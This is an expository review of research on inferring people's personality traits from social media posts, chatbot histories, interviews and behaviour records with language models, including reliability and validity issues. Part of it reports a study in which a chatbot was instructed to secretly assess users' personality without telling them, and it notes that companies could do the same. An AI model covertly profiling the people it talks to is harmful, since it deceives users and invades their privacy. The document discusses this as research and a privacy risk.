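Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the last 200 status updates from each Facebook user in a sample, about 3,400 words per person. The correlations between inferred and self-reported trait scores averaged about 0.29. Park and colleagues had reached 0.35 to 0.43 on Facebook posts, but only after fitting their models to data from 66,732 users who had also answered a personality questionnaire. An attacker who could never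 recruit such a sample can now achieve most of that accuracy with a prompt.

### How reliable is a simple prompt?

The results depend heavily on the text. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, tested GPT-4 and four small open models on 2,467 stream-of-consciousness essays, the combined Facebook status updates of about 250 myPersonality users, and 14,221 Reddit posts. The models had to label each trait as present or absent. Only 13 of the 135 combinations of model, trait, collection and prompt reached an F1 of 0.5 on both classes. That is a low bar, since the essay writers split almost evenly on every trait and a coin toss would score about 0.5 on both classes for them. The most balanced result, for agreeableness on Facebook, was about 0.6.

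Two features of the design made the task harder than it would be for an attacker. First, the models judged each Reddit post separately instead of reading everything a user had written, and the median post had 25 words. Second, Di Cursi and colleagues told the open models, in the shorter of two prompts, to evaluate the text and not the person, because many models refuse to assess people psychologically. An anxious person can write a calm post about bicycle repair, and a model that follows the instruction will correctly rate that post as calm and so misjudge the person who wrote it.

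Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, got much better results from richer material. Their participants either recorded whatever was going through their minds or kept daily video diaries. Seven commercial models used the words to predict how each person would answer personality questions. *Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026) reports that the correlation between these predictions and self-reports was 0.415 for the streams of thought. Agreement was strongest when Wright and colleagues averaged the scores from different models, probably because averaging cancels errors that only one model makes. The scores also predicted some daily behaviours and mental health outcomes.

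*Say what's on your mind*, the University of Michigan's announcement of these results, claims that the AI scores often matched people's self-ratings better than ratings by friends or family did. But it later says that the study did not test how AI compares with friends or family. The claim presumably relies on levels of agreement from other research, which used different people and questionnaires. That makes it weaker than the 2015 Facebook comparison, in which friends rated the same users.

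Simple prompts failed almost completely on interviews. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5 mini transcripts from 518 people, averaging nearly 3,000 words each. The highest correlation for any trait was 0.158, for conscientiousness, and the correlation for extraversion was slightly negative. Asking the model to reason step by step before scoring made little difference. A longer text does not guarantee a better estimate, but these interview data may also be unusual, as the training results discussed later suggest.

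### What do ChatGPT histories reveal?

People usually write to a chatbot because they want something done, such as a letter drafted or a bug fixed, so their chat logs are mostly closer to behavioural residue than to a diary. *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026) uses the ChatGPT logs of 668 people from the United States and the United Kingdom who also took a standard personality test. The logs contain 62,090 conversations, or about 93 per person.

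Cögendez and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, by continuing its training on conversations labelled with the writer's traits. In that respect, their method is closer to the older Facebook studies than to zero-shot inference, which prompts a model without training it on labelled examples. The fine-tuned models sorted people into three classes per trait and beat random guessing "in multiple cases", which implies that in other cases they did not.

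The abstract's main example is extraversion, for which accuracy was 44% better than the baseline on conversations about relationships and personal reflection. If the baseline was right a third of the time, the model was right about 48% of the time. Assuming bell-curve distributions, that would correspond to a correlation of a little under 0.5, somewhat higher than the Danish phone model's for the same trait. But this is one of many combinations of trait and topic, so luck may have contributed.

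Accuracy reached 61% at best, according to *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026). Calling every Dota 2 player highly agreeable would have been right 60% of the time, so this result is less impressive than it would be if the three classes were equally common.

Press accounts differ on which traits were easiest to predict. Desmarais names agreeableness and emotional stability, with conscientiousness the hardest, while RBC-Ukraine's *Your ChatGPT conversations may expose your personality, researchers warn* (2026) names extraversion and neuroticism. Emotional stability is the opposite end of neuroticism, so they differ only on agreeableness and extraversion. Both could be right if one ranked the traits by raw accuracy and the other by improvement over the baseline. When most people fall into the same class on a trait, accuracy will be high but there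 is little room to improve on the baseline.

The topics make some sense, because people who ask for advice about a party or a quarrel have to describe how they deal with others, which is informative about extraversion. RBC-Ukraine also reports that conversations about religion revealed conscientiousness. Longer chat histories gave better predictions, which is expected if only a few percent of conversations contain anything personal.

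Chat histories seem to reveal demographic facts more readily than personality. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The researchers removed messages in which people stated their age, gender, religion or family role, then used the open model Llama 3.3, without training it for the task, to infer each user's country, gender and age bracket. Weighted F1, which gives common classes more weight, was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. The first 5% of a history contained most of the information about country and gender.

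Errors like those in that study could also affect personality estimates. The model tended to treat technical questions as a sign of a male user, and it classified half of the women as men. It did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. A model could similarly judge extraversion or anxiety based on how a typical programmer behaves, and its estimates would then describe the stereotype of a group instead of the individual.

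### Why does it help to ask questions?

Unlike a bank record or phone log, a chatbot can ask about whatever is missing. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) tested how much this matters in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*. They randomly assigned 566 Americans to chatbots that ran on GPT-4 with different instructions. Each participant sent 15 messages and then filled in the 60-item BFI-2. GPT-4 then estimated the five traits from the transcript three times, and the researchers averaged the estimates.

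| Chatbot's instructions | Mean correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the user's personality without revealing it | 0.443 | 0.245 to 0.640 |
| Get to know the user | 0.218 | 0.066 to 0.373 |
| Be a helpful assistant | 0.117 | −0.004 to 0.209 |

The instructions to participants made no significant difference. Half were told to have a natural conversation and half could use the chatbot however they liked, but both groups revealed much more about their personality when the chatbot was trying to draw it out. Participants rated the chatbot that was secretly assessing them about as natural and pleasant as the one that was only getting to know them, and they rated the plain assistant the least natural.

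The same model scored all the transcripts, so the difference comes from what the transcripts contained. Someone who spends 15 messages on a spreadsheet formula has no reason to mention parties, deadlines or worries, much like a Dota 2 player whose role gives few chances to help. A question gives people a reason to mention these things. It also makes people easier to compare, because their answers depend more on who they are and less on the task they brought.

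The answers people give to a model's questions also resemble the questionnaire that researchers use to check the results. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash hold 20 short conversations with each participant, four per trait. One opened by asking whether, after an exhausting day, the person would rather be alone or call a friend, which is much like an item on an extraversion scale. The resulting trait scores correlated with those from a 50-item questionnaire, from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. With only 33 participants, the 95% confidence interval for agreeableness runs from about 0.04 to 0.64.

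Participants in that study rated the chatbot's and the questionnaire's profiles as equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5. This is weak evidence of accuracy, since people readily accept flattering or vague descriptions of themselves. Matšenas and colleagues also call the two methods statistically equivalent for three traits because their average scores did not differ significantly. But a sample of 33 is too small to detect many real differences, as they acknowledge, and two methods can produce the same average while ranking people quite differently.

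Eliciting evidence is therefore closer to giving someone a personality test without telling them than to inferring traits from their behaviour. This matters for privacy because the company that runs a chatbot can change its instructions so that it starts asking, while a stranger with a leaked chat log has only what the user happened to write. Even without asking, the company should be able to do better than the plain assistant's 0.117, which came from one short session, because it holds months of conversations.

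Streams of thought and diaries fall in between. Wright and colleagues' participants had agreed to talk about themselves, although they were not answering questions about their traits. People rarely talk about themselves for long when asking for help with a task, so the study's 0.415 should not be taken as the accuracy to expect from ordinary chat logs or work emails.

### Does training on questionnaire scores help?

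*Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* compares several ways of scoring written answers to open-ended questions. Scores from fine-tuned models agreed most with self-reports, and zero-shot scores, which use no task-specific training data, agreed least.

The interview study appears to show a far larger benefit. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on data from 80% of their participants and tested it on the remaining 20%, about 104 people. They did this twice with the same settings.

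| Trait | GPT-5 mini, simple prompt | GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned (two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.03 | −0.09, −0.14 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.16 | 0.69, 0.72 |
| Extraversion | −0.09 | 0.39, 0.17 |
| Agreeableness | 0.07 | 0.63, 0.63 |
| Neuroticism | −0.03 | 0.42, 0.40 |

These results are higher than those in the preprint *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (2025), which did not include a fine-tuned GPT model and where every correlation was below 0.26. That upper limit is now out of date, but there are good reasons to doubt that the new figures measure how well a model reads personality.

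The correlation of 0.72 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.61 to 0.80, so it is too large to be a fluke of the test sample. It is also far higher than any in the large Facebook studies. The questionnaire had only two statements per trait, and Zhu and colleagues estimate its reliability for conscientiousness at 0.69. Correcting for this unreliability raises the correlation to about 0.86. A few minutes of talk about stressful experiences would then reveal nearly everything about how organised people consider themselves but nothing about their openness, which was among the most predictable traits on Facebook.

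A more likely explanation is that the model learned to recognise which study each person came from. The 518 participants came from five projects on firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, survivors of injury or trauma, first-year students and other adults. Each project used different interview questions, so the transcripts make the groups easy to tell apart. If average scores differed a lot between the groups, a model could get a high correlation by identifying each person's group and predicting that group's average score.

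Conscientiousness scores had a standard deviation of 1.30 on a five-point scale. Average scores for conscientiousness and agreeableness were below the midpoint, although people usually rate themselves well above it on both traits. Large differences between the groups could produce these figures, as could differences in how the five projects recorded the answers. Recording differences would also explain why simple prompts failed, since a model given no training data cannot adjust for them.

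The same study also tried a simpler method, which turned each transcript into a list of numbers and fitted a linear regression. Its average correlation was 0.31 when Zhu and colleagues trained it on 82 people and 0.27 when they trained it on 414. More examples should have helped if the regression was learning the subtle marks of a trait. Distinguishing five groups takes few examples, so the lack of improvement is a further clue that the regression relied on group differences. Zhu and colleagues suggest that its fixed settings may be partly responsible, which could also be true. Calculating the correlations within each group, or training on four groups and testing on the fifth, would show how much of the 0.72 remains without the differences between groups.

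Accuracies near 90% deserve even more suspicion. Zhu and colleagues list two earlier studies, by Christian and others and by Sirasapalli and Malla, that reached 88.5% and 87.9% when sorting people into high and low. If a trait splits evenly and a fifth of the variation in questionnaire scores is random error, even a model that measured everyone's true level perfectly would put only about 85% of people in the same half as their questionnaire did. A higher figure suggests that one class was much more common than the other, that the same person's posts appeared in both the training and the test data, or that the labels did not come from a Big Five questionnaire. Sirasapalli and Malla converted some of their labels from Myers-Briggs types. Readers can't interpret a company's claim of 90% accuracy unless the company explains what it predicted and what it compared the predictions with.

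### Is the model or the writing the weak point?

Most of these studies used models that are small, old or both.

| Study | Models | Trained on trait scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Peters and Matz | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | No |
| Peters and colleagues | GPT-4 | No |
| Di Cursi and colleagues | GPT-4, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B, Phi-3 | No |
| Matšenas and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | No |
| Wright and colleagues | Seven commercial models, including versions of ChatGPT and Claude | No |
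| Cögendez and colleagues | RoBERTa-base | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5 mini (prompted), GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 2 7B and RoBERTa-base (fine-tuned) | Some |

RoBERTa-base can process only about 400 words at a time, so researchers have to split a long writing history into pieces and combine the results. Newer models can process many conversations together and detect, for instance, that someone who apologises in every work email never does so to friends. But better models will help only if the writing contains evidence of personality that older models missed.

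Missing evidence may be the bigger problem. In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments*, models trained to reproduce direct evaluations of the written answers, instead of the writers' self-reports, reached an average correlation of 0.83. Wigler and colleagues cite work by Speer and others in which a fine-tuned model's agreement with self-reports was 0.53. Models can apparently judge quite well what a text expresses, but this matches how writers see themselves only moderately.

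Wigler and colleagues instead made sure that the text contained evidence of personality. Claude Opus 4.6 turned the questionnaire answers of each of 290 real people into a detailed character description. Another model, usually GPT-4.1, played that character in a 24-part interview about the character's life. A third model then read only the interview and estimated the person's original scores. The questionnaire measured six traits: the Big Five in a slightly different arrangement, plus honesty-humility.

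The estimates correlated with the real people's scores at 0.75 on average, from 0.68 for conscientiousness to 0.83 for extraversion. Results were nearly the same whether Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 Flash did the scoring. These models are much newer than those in most of the other studies, but they would not reach 0.75 on human writing. The interviews were written from descriptions based on all 60 questionnaire answers, so the writing was in effect an attempt to express every trait. Language models may also share ideas about how introverts talk that don't match how real introverts talk.

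The experiment serves the same purpose as the artificial players in the shooter game. It shows that a model can recover traits when they reliably shape the text. Human writing also depends on many other things, such as the topic, the reader and the writer's mood that day, and even a better model cannot recover a trait that did not influence the words.

### Flattering scores and the pull towards the average

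Several studies have found that language models lean towards socially desirable answers. Di Cursi and colleagues describe work by Ganesan and others in which GPT-3 often rated Facebook users high in openness and low in neuroticism. They also describe a Czech study of 155 people in which GPT-4 frequently answered "high" and rarely "low".

One possible cause is the training that makes chatbots pleasant to talk to. A November 2026 announcement from Mainz University, *Chatbots with personality?*, reports that seven language models described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than 70 humans did. If a model assumes a similar profile when a text contains little evidence of personality, its guesses about people will be too favourable. The texts may also contribute, since people tend to be polite in cover letters and requests for help.

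The prompt itself can introduce bias. When Di Cursi and colleagues added detailed descriptions of each trait, the models found more of the people who had the trait but also wrongly attributed it to more of those who did not. The published template describes at length what should count as a 1 but gives only a list of adjectives for a 0. This imbalance might explain much of the shift. The shift was not simply flattery, since it also occurred for neuroticism.

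The models' estimates are not always flattering. In the chatbot experiment by Peters and colleagues, GPT-4 generally scored people lower than they scored themselves, which is flattering for neuroticism but not for the other four traits. Since people also flatter themselves on questionnaires, less flattering estimates could be more accurate.

A separate distortion affects models fitted to questionnaire scores. Their predictions stay close to the average unless the evidence is strong, because this keeps squared errors small. Suppose the average extraversion score is 3.2, the standard deviation is 0.7, and a model's predictions correlate at 0.3 with the real scores. The standard deviation of the predictions will be only 0.3 times that of the real scores, so about 95% of predictions will fall between 2.8 and 3.6. People who score 4.6 on the questionnaire, higher than nearly everyone else, will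 get an average prediction of 3.3.

Estimates should be this cautious when the evidence is weak, but those from models given a simple prompt often are not. These models have not been given data on how widely real scores vary or how often their own estimates are wrong. Asking for a confidence rating with each score did not help when Piastra and Catellani tried it, because the ratings were unreliable and the estimates got worse.

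These distortions matter most when a decision depends on a fixed cut-off. If every estimate of agreeableness is half a point too high, an employer that rejects everyone below 3 will let through people it meant to exclude. A few hundred questionnaires would be enough to estimate the average error and the proper spread for each trait and adjust the estimates accordingly, though this would not raise the correlation.

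## Are the questionnaires to blame for the low correlations?

The questionnaires are partly to blame, but they are probably not the main cause. A correlation with self-report scores depends on the questionnaire as well as the model. People's answers contain some random error, and people can also be consistently wrong about themselves. Random error is easier to allow for, because a simple formula estimates how much it lowers a correlation.

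### How random error lowers a correlation

Suppose that a questionnaire score is someone's true level of a trait plus an error unrelated to anything else. The errors spread the scores out more widely but don't move together with any other measure, so they dilute the correlation. How much they do so depends on reliability, the share of the variation in a score that is not random error:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

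Gladstone and colleagues used this formula on their predictions from bank records, but corrected only for error in the questionnaire. This is sensible, because error in a prediction is part of its inaccuracy, and anyone who uses the prediction has to accept that error.

Their agreeableness scale had a reliability of only 0.33. The square root of 0.33 is 0.57, so even perfect predictions of people's true agreeableness would have correlated with the scores at only about 0.57. For extraversion, with a reliability of 0.75, the ceiling was 0.87. Dividing each observed correlation by its trait's ceiling raised the Big Five average from 0.15 to 0.21. That is a large relative increase, but it only raises the shared variance from about 2% to about 4%.

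### Does the correction go too far?

The reliabilities in the spending study are Cronbach's alphas, which measure internal consistency, or how well the statements in a scale correlate with one another. If *k* is the number of statements and *c* is the average correlation between them, alpha is roughly *k* × *c* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *c*). The two agreeableness statements correlated at 0.20, which gives 2 × 0.20 ÷ 1.20 = 0.33. Twelve statements with the same average correlation would have an alpha of 0.75, so a low alpha can just mean that a scale is short.

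Alpha also counts as error everything the statements don't have in common. Suppose one statement is about trusting people and the other about finding fault with them. Someone who trusts people but constantly criticises them will give answers that seem to conflict, but may well give the same answers next month. The spending study used the ten-statement questionnaire from *Measuring personality in one minute or less* (Rammstedt and John, 2007). With two statements per trait, it makes sense to choose ones that cover different parts of the trait, but this lowers alpha.

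Retest correlations avoid the problem because only changes between two sittings count as error. If the scales in the spending study had an average retest correlation of 0.70, which is towards the low end for Big Five questionnaires, the corrected average would be about 0.18 instead of 0.21. But retest correlations can overstate reliability, because a stable habit of agreeing with everything raises them. They also don't account for the parts of a trait that two statements leave out.

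The choice of questionnaire makes little difference to the average correlation, but it can change which traits look predictable. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rate the personalities of 1,214 Italian Facebook users from two years of activity. They compared the ratings with the users' answers to another questionnaire, which had two statements per trait. The correlations below allow for age and sex, and those with self-reports use the average of both models' ratings.

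| Trait | Alpha of the questionnaire scale | Correlation with self-reports | Corrected correlation | Correlation between the two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Extraversion | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Agreeableness | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Neuroticism | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.58 |

The correction moves openness above extraversion as the trait with the highest correlation, and agreeableness above conscientiousness, only because the openness and agreeableness scales have lower alphas. Marengo and colleagues say that one could argue for ignoring alpha on scales this short, in which case the new order means little. The abstract gives only the corrected figures and doesn't label them as corrected, so someone who reads no further will think the models did better than they did.

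### Do longer questionnaires help?

Di Cursi and colleagues note that short questionnaires generally give weaker results. If short questionnaires were the main problem, studies with long ones should find much higher correlations. The Munich phone study used 300 questions and still found correlations of only 0.37 for extraversion and 0.05 for agreeableness. If its extraversion scale had a reliability of 0.90, correcting for measurement error would raise the correlation to 0.39. A true correlation of 0.70 would show up as 0.37 only if the reliability were 0.28, lower than that of any two-statement scale above.

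The chatbot experiment with three sets of instructions is even clearer evidence. All participants took the same 60-item questionnaire, yet the average correlation was nearly four times as high when the chatbot was instructed to assess the user as when it was a plain assistant.

Random error in the predictions doesn't explain the low correlations either, at least for the Italian Facebook users. The language models' extraversion ratings from one year of activity correlated at 0.57 with those from the next. If 0.57 is the reliability of a one-year rating, the formula gives a ceiling of √(0.57 × 0.70) = 0.63. The observed correlations for single years were 0.19 and 0.21, so removing random error from both the ratings and the questionnaire scores would raise them to only about 0.3.

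Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev (2021), in *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment*, looked for the highest correlations that anyone had credibly achieved. They collected 220 papers published since 2017, but only 44 made clear that the researchers had kept the data for fitting, tuning and testing separate. They then dropped papers whose results they could not convert to correlations, and a few others, which left 24 studies. The upper limits for the Big Five ranged from 0.42 to 0.48 across the traits. Some later studies have found higher correlations, mainly by asking people questions that draw out their personality.

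By comparison, two different Big Five questionnaires usually correlate at 0.6 to 0.9 on the same trait. Novikov and colleagues conclude that predicted scores can't simply be used in place of the original traits. That seems right, but the comparison somewhat favours the questionnaires. Someone who fills in two of them brings the same self-image and answering habits to both, which raises the correlation even where the person is mistaken about themselves.

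### What might self-reports get wrong?

A statement such as "Is outgoing, sociable" doesn't specify a standard, so people probably compare themselves with those around them. If a programmer and a nightclub promoter both go out twice a week, the programmer may seem very sociable among colleagues who stay at home, while the promoter may feel unsociable. Both can answer honestly and get different scores, so a model given the same behaviour for both will be wrong about at least one of them.

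People also differ in how they use a questionnaire. Some agree with nearly everything, some avoid the ends of the scale, and some hardly read the statements. *Careless Responding Threatens Factorial Analytic Results and Construct Validity of Personality Measure* reports seven significant correlations between different traits in the full sample, but only three without the careless respondents. Careless answers might create correlations between unrelated traits. However, a smaller sample will also produce fewer significant results, and five of the seven correlations were in ratings by peers.

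Self-image is harder to correct for than carelessness because people's biases differ. If everyone overrated their own agreeableness by half a point, correlations would stay the same. In *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center, the psychologist Simine Vazire argues that people have so much at stake in judging themselves that strong motives distort their judgments, and not always in a flattering direction. Vazire writes in an article for the Association for Psychological Science that when people rated their own intelligence and looks, some guessed too high and others too low, and the ratings had almost no relation to reality. People close to them were often more flattering, but still gave higher ratings to those who were smarter or better-looking.

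### When do other people know better?

Acquaintances' ratings usually correlate with self-reports at only about 0.40 to 0.60, so a model that perfectly reproduced a well-informed friend's opinion would do no better. The Facebook models' 0.3 to 0.4 is close to that range, but the spending model's 0.15 is far below it. A model trained on self-reports could exceed the range, because it can also learn to detect how people like to see themselves.

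People are probably not the best judges of their own personality when it comes to visible behaviour, although most assume they are, as Vazire and Mehl point out in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*. *Accurate Self-Knowledge*, a section of a W. W. Norton psychology textbook, describes a 1996 study by Kolar and others that collected judgements from participants and their close acquaintances. The acquaintances predicted behaviour better in nearly every comparison, including how assertive participants would be in the laboratory and how much they would talk.

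Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, proposed a general account, the self-other knowledge asymmetry model. It makes two predictions:

- People should judge themselves more accurately than others do on traits that are hard to observe, such as neuroticism. A friend may never notice that someone lies awake worrying.
- Others should be more accurate on traits where one end is much more desirable than the other, such as intellect. Few people can be neutral about whether they are clever.

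Vazire tested the account on 165 people who rated themselves and were rated by four friends and up to four strangers. The finding about intelligence and looks fits the second prediction. The textbook cites Vazire's study as evidence that people know their own emotional lives best.

If the account is right, errors in the questionnaires explain the low correlations better for some traits than for others. Self-report is probably the best practical measure of neuroticism, so the Munich phone models most likely failed to predict emotional stability because phone logs contain little evidence of it. By the same account, self-reports are less accurate for openness because it includes intellect, so a model that rates people as less open than they claim to be is more likely to be right than one that disagrees with them about neuroticism.

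### Is a model that disagrees with the questionnaire wrong?

When a model's prediction differs from a person's self-report, the prediction may be wrong, it may reflect something the person has not noticed, or it may measure some other characteristic. A correlation with self-reports cannot separate these possibilities. Lu and colleagues call this usual check potentially circular when the reason for studying behaviour was to avoid relying on self-reports. If a model is wrong in the same direction as people's self-image, its errors will be scored as correct predictions.

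Agreement between models doesn't show whether the questionnaires are to blame. The two language models that rated the Italian Facebook users agreed with each other far more than with the users, at 0.83 against 0.23 for extraversion. Marengo and colleagues suggest that the models are like the outsiders in Vazire's account, who can judge visible traits well, and take the agreement as a sign that these traits show in people's posts. But the models read the same posts and probably learned from much of the same text, so they could also agree because they share stereotypes. Novikov and colleagues note that human strangers, too, agree with one another about a person much more than they agree with that person.

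Another approach is to look at the evidence a model uses. Novikov and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Lynn and others in which two personality researchers separated text that revealed a lot about its writer from text that revealed little. Their choices matched the model's for openness and agreeableness, but no better than chance for the other three traits. The model may have found clues that experts overlook, or it may have relied on something that happens to correlate with a trait in one group of people, such as a topic popular among students. *From direct scoring to cue integration*, from September 2026, similarly notes that a model can pick up patterns that vary with personality scores without capturing why they are relevant.

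### Do five scores measure five different traits?

A good measure of conscientiousness should agree with other measures of conscientiousness (convergent validity) but not too closely with measures of different traits (discriminant validity). Predicted scores often have poor discriminant validity.

The clearest figures come from *How well can an AI chatbot infer personality?* (Fan, Sun and colleagues, 2023), in which 1,444 American undergraduates talked to a chatbot for 20 to 30 minutes and took a 300-item questionnaire. Scores predicted from the chats correlated at 0.48 on average with questionnaire scores for the same trait, but predicted scores for different traits correlated with one another at 0.35. On questionnaires, correlations between different traits often exceed 0.2 but only occasionally reach 0.3.

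Other studies show the same overlap between predicted traits. Novikov and colleagues examined two in which predicted traits often correlated more strongly with each other than with the questionnaire scores they were meant to predict. In a third study, Calefato and others ran an existing prediction tool on data from software developers and found that two underlying dimensions accounted for 72% of the variation in the five predicted scores. If every pair of traits correlated at 0.2, two dimensions would account for only about half.

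Suppose, for example, that we can infer only a person's age from a set of records, and that conscientiousness and agreeableness both rise with age. A linear model will predict higher scores on both traits for older people. The two sets of predictions will correlate perfectly, even if each correlates at only 0.2 with its own questionnaire score. Real records contain more information than age, but the same few clues can influence several predictions, as swearing and cheerful words did in the Facebook posts.

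Purely random error in the questionnaires would not push the predictions for different traits in the same direction, but shared answering habits could. If some people flatter themselves on every trait, a model trained on their answers may learn to detect self-flattery and raise all the desirable scores together.

A predicted profile with five scores contains less information than it appears to. A profile of someone as very conscientious but disagreeable is especially doubtful, because the model may not distinguish those traits well. However, *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports some evidence of discriminant validity for scores based on written answers.

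### Do the predicted scores say anything about real life?

When a model and a questionnaire disagree, one way to judge between them is to see which better predicts something that neither measured. Researchers have seldom done this. Most of the 220 papers that Novikov and colleagues reviewed only checked whether predictions agreed with the personality scores used as labels. None tested whether predicted scores added any information beyond other measures.

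Fan and colleagues did, obtaining grades from the university and peer ratings of college adjustment for 407 of their students. The chatbot-based scores were consistent enough to count as reliable, but they predicted these outcomes only weakly. In some analyses they improved on predictions from the questionnaire alone, so they apparently captured something useful that the questionnaire missed, though it may not have been personality. Half an hour of writing also shows how well a student writes, which probably helps with grades.

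*Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring* reports less encouraging results from 159 people, mostly job candidates in Serbia and Montenegro. A chatbot's scores agreed well with conventional tests for extraversion and conscientiousness but not for the other three traits. The chatbot's scores were less affected by people's wish to look good, which should be an advantage in hiring, but they did not significantly predict real-world outcomes. In a sample of this size, a simple correlation below about 0.16 would not be significant, so the scores may still have had some weak predictive value.

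## Why does behaviour carry so little information about broad traits?

Errors in the questionnaires explain only a small part of why predictions are weak, so most of the weakness probably comes from behaviour itself. Psychologists were debating how well traits match behaviour decades before they could analyse phone logs.

### Do people behave consistently?

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed studies that had observed the same people in different situations. The most talkative people at a party, for example, were often not among the most talkative in a seminar, although they should be if traits drive behaviour. Fleeson reports in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004) that the correlations Mischel found were no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4. Mischel put the limit at about 0.30 for correlations between personality questionnaires and behaviour.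 Many psychologists concluded that traits did not exist and that people mostly respond to the situation they are in.

Models that use Facebook likes and phone logs perform close to Mischel's limit, but they can't simply be hitting the same limit, because his applied mainly to behaviour on one occasion and the Munich phone models used a month of events.

Seymour Epstein argued in 1979 that a single act is too unreliable and too narrow to measure a broad trait, much as one question makes a poor exam. Averaging over many occasions lets the effects of particular situations cancel out, but Epstein also warned that averaging the wrong things together can make a measure worse.

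Fleeson's studies supported both sides. Participants carried handheld computers for a few weeks and rated their current behaviour from 1 to 7 on each of the five traits several times a day. A typical person's ratings varied more between occasions than average ratings varied between people. Yet people's averages for one week correlated at about 0.9 with their averages for another.

These findings are compatible. Suppose 40% of the variation in the ratings is between people and 60% is within them. People's ratings at one random moment then correlate at only 0.40 with their ratings at another. But their averages over 20 random moments correlate with their averages over another 20 at 20 × 0.40 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.40) = 0.93, by the formula that gives Cronbach's alpha.

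Other studies found similar variability. *How Stable, Really?* summarises work by Fleeson and Gallagher in which the typical person "routinely and regularly expressed most levels of most states". *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* reports that differences between people accounted for 48% of the variation in extraversion and 58% in agreeableness. They accounted for only 11% to 25% of the variation in how people described their situations, which changed even more from moment to moment. This helps explain why averaging removes so much of a situation's effect.

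Situations therefore explain why one act says little about someone, but not why a month of acts still leaves so much unexplained.

Fleeson's 0.9 is also the correlation of behaviour with itself, not with a questionnaire. In *Trait agreeableness moderates the relationship between induced state agreeableness and feeling states*, 74 people completed a personality questionnaire and repeatedly rated their own behaviour. Their average ratings correlated with their questionnaire scores at 0.44 for conscientiousness but only 0.18 for agreeableness (95% confidence interval about −0.05 to 0.39). Some ratings came from weeks when the researchers were trying to make participants more agreeable or conscientious, which may have obscured differences between people. Still, these participants were describing their behaviour in terms of the trait, whereas a phone records that someone made a call but not how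 outgoing they were.

### Why does more of the same data stop helping?

Suppose that each act correlates with a trait at *r*, and that any two acts correlate with each other at *c*. The average of *n* acts then correlates with the trait at

*r* × √*n* ÷ √(1 + (*n* − 1) × *c*)

If the trait and every act are scaled to have a variance of 1, the sum of *n* acts has a covariance of *n* × *r* with the trait. The sum's variance is *n* + *n* × (*n* − 1) × *c*, where the first term comes from the acts' own variances and the second from the covariances between them. Dividing the covariance with the trait by the square root of this variance gives the formula. The average of the acts has the same correlation with the trait as their sum.

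The table assumes *r* = 0.10 and *c* = 0.05, so each act is almost useless on its own. The last column gives the correlation between two separate averages of the same number of acts.

| Acts averaged | Correlation with the trait | Correlation with another such average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| 30 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| 300 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.98 |
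| No limit | 0.45 | 1.00 |

Averaging 30 acts raises the correlation with the trait a great deal, as Epstein argued. Averaging another 270 adds only 0.08, and the correlation cannot exceed *r* ÷ √*c*, or 0.45, however many acts are included. An average of 300 acts is about as stable as Fleeson's weekly averages, yet four-fifths of its variation is unrelated to the trait.

How accurately a large number of acts can measure a trait depends on what else those acts have in common. If each act correlates at 0.10 with the trait and the acts share nothing else, any two of them should correlate at 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, and averaging enough of them would measure the trait almost perfectly. They correlate at 0.05, so most of what they share comes from something else, such as the person's job, income or family. Averaging doesn't remove these influences, because they stay the same from one act to the next.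 A receptionist who makes forty calls a day for work will look sociable even in a year of records, whether or not they are.

Real models give informative acts more weight instead of taking a simple average, but they seem to have the same kind of limit. Gladstone and colleagues' predictions from spending improved from 0.15 with one month of records to 0.19 with six, but did not improve further with a full year. If each month counts as one act, applying the formula to the first two figures gives a limit of about 0.20.

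How the acts are spread over time also matters. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* analysed more than 250 people who took a battery of tests over several days. Their scores became more reliable with more trials, but a stable, trait-like measure might require more than one session. Similarly, 300 messages from one evening come from the same mood and conversation, so they probably reveal less about their writer than 300 messages from different weeks.

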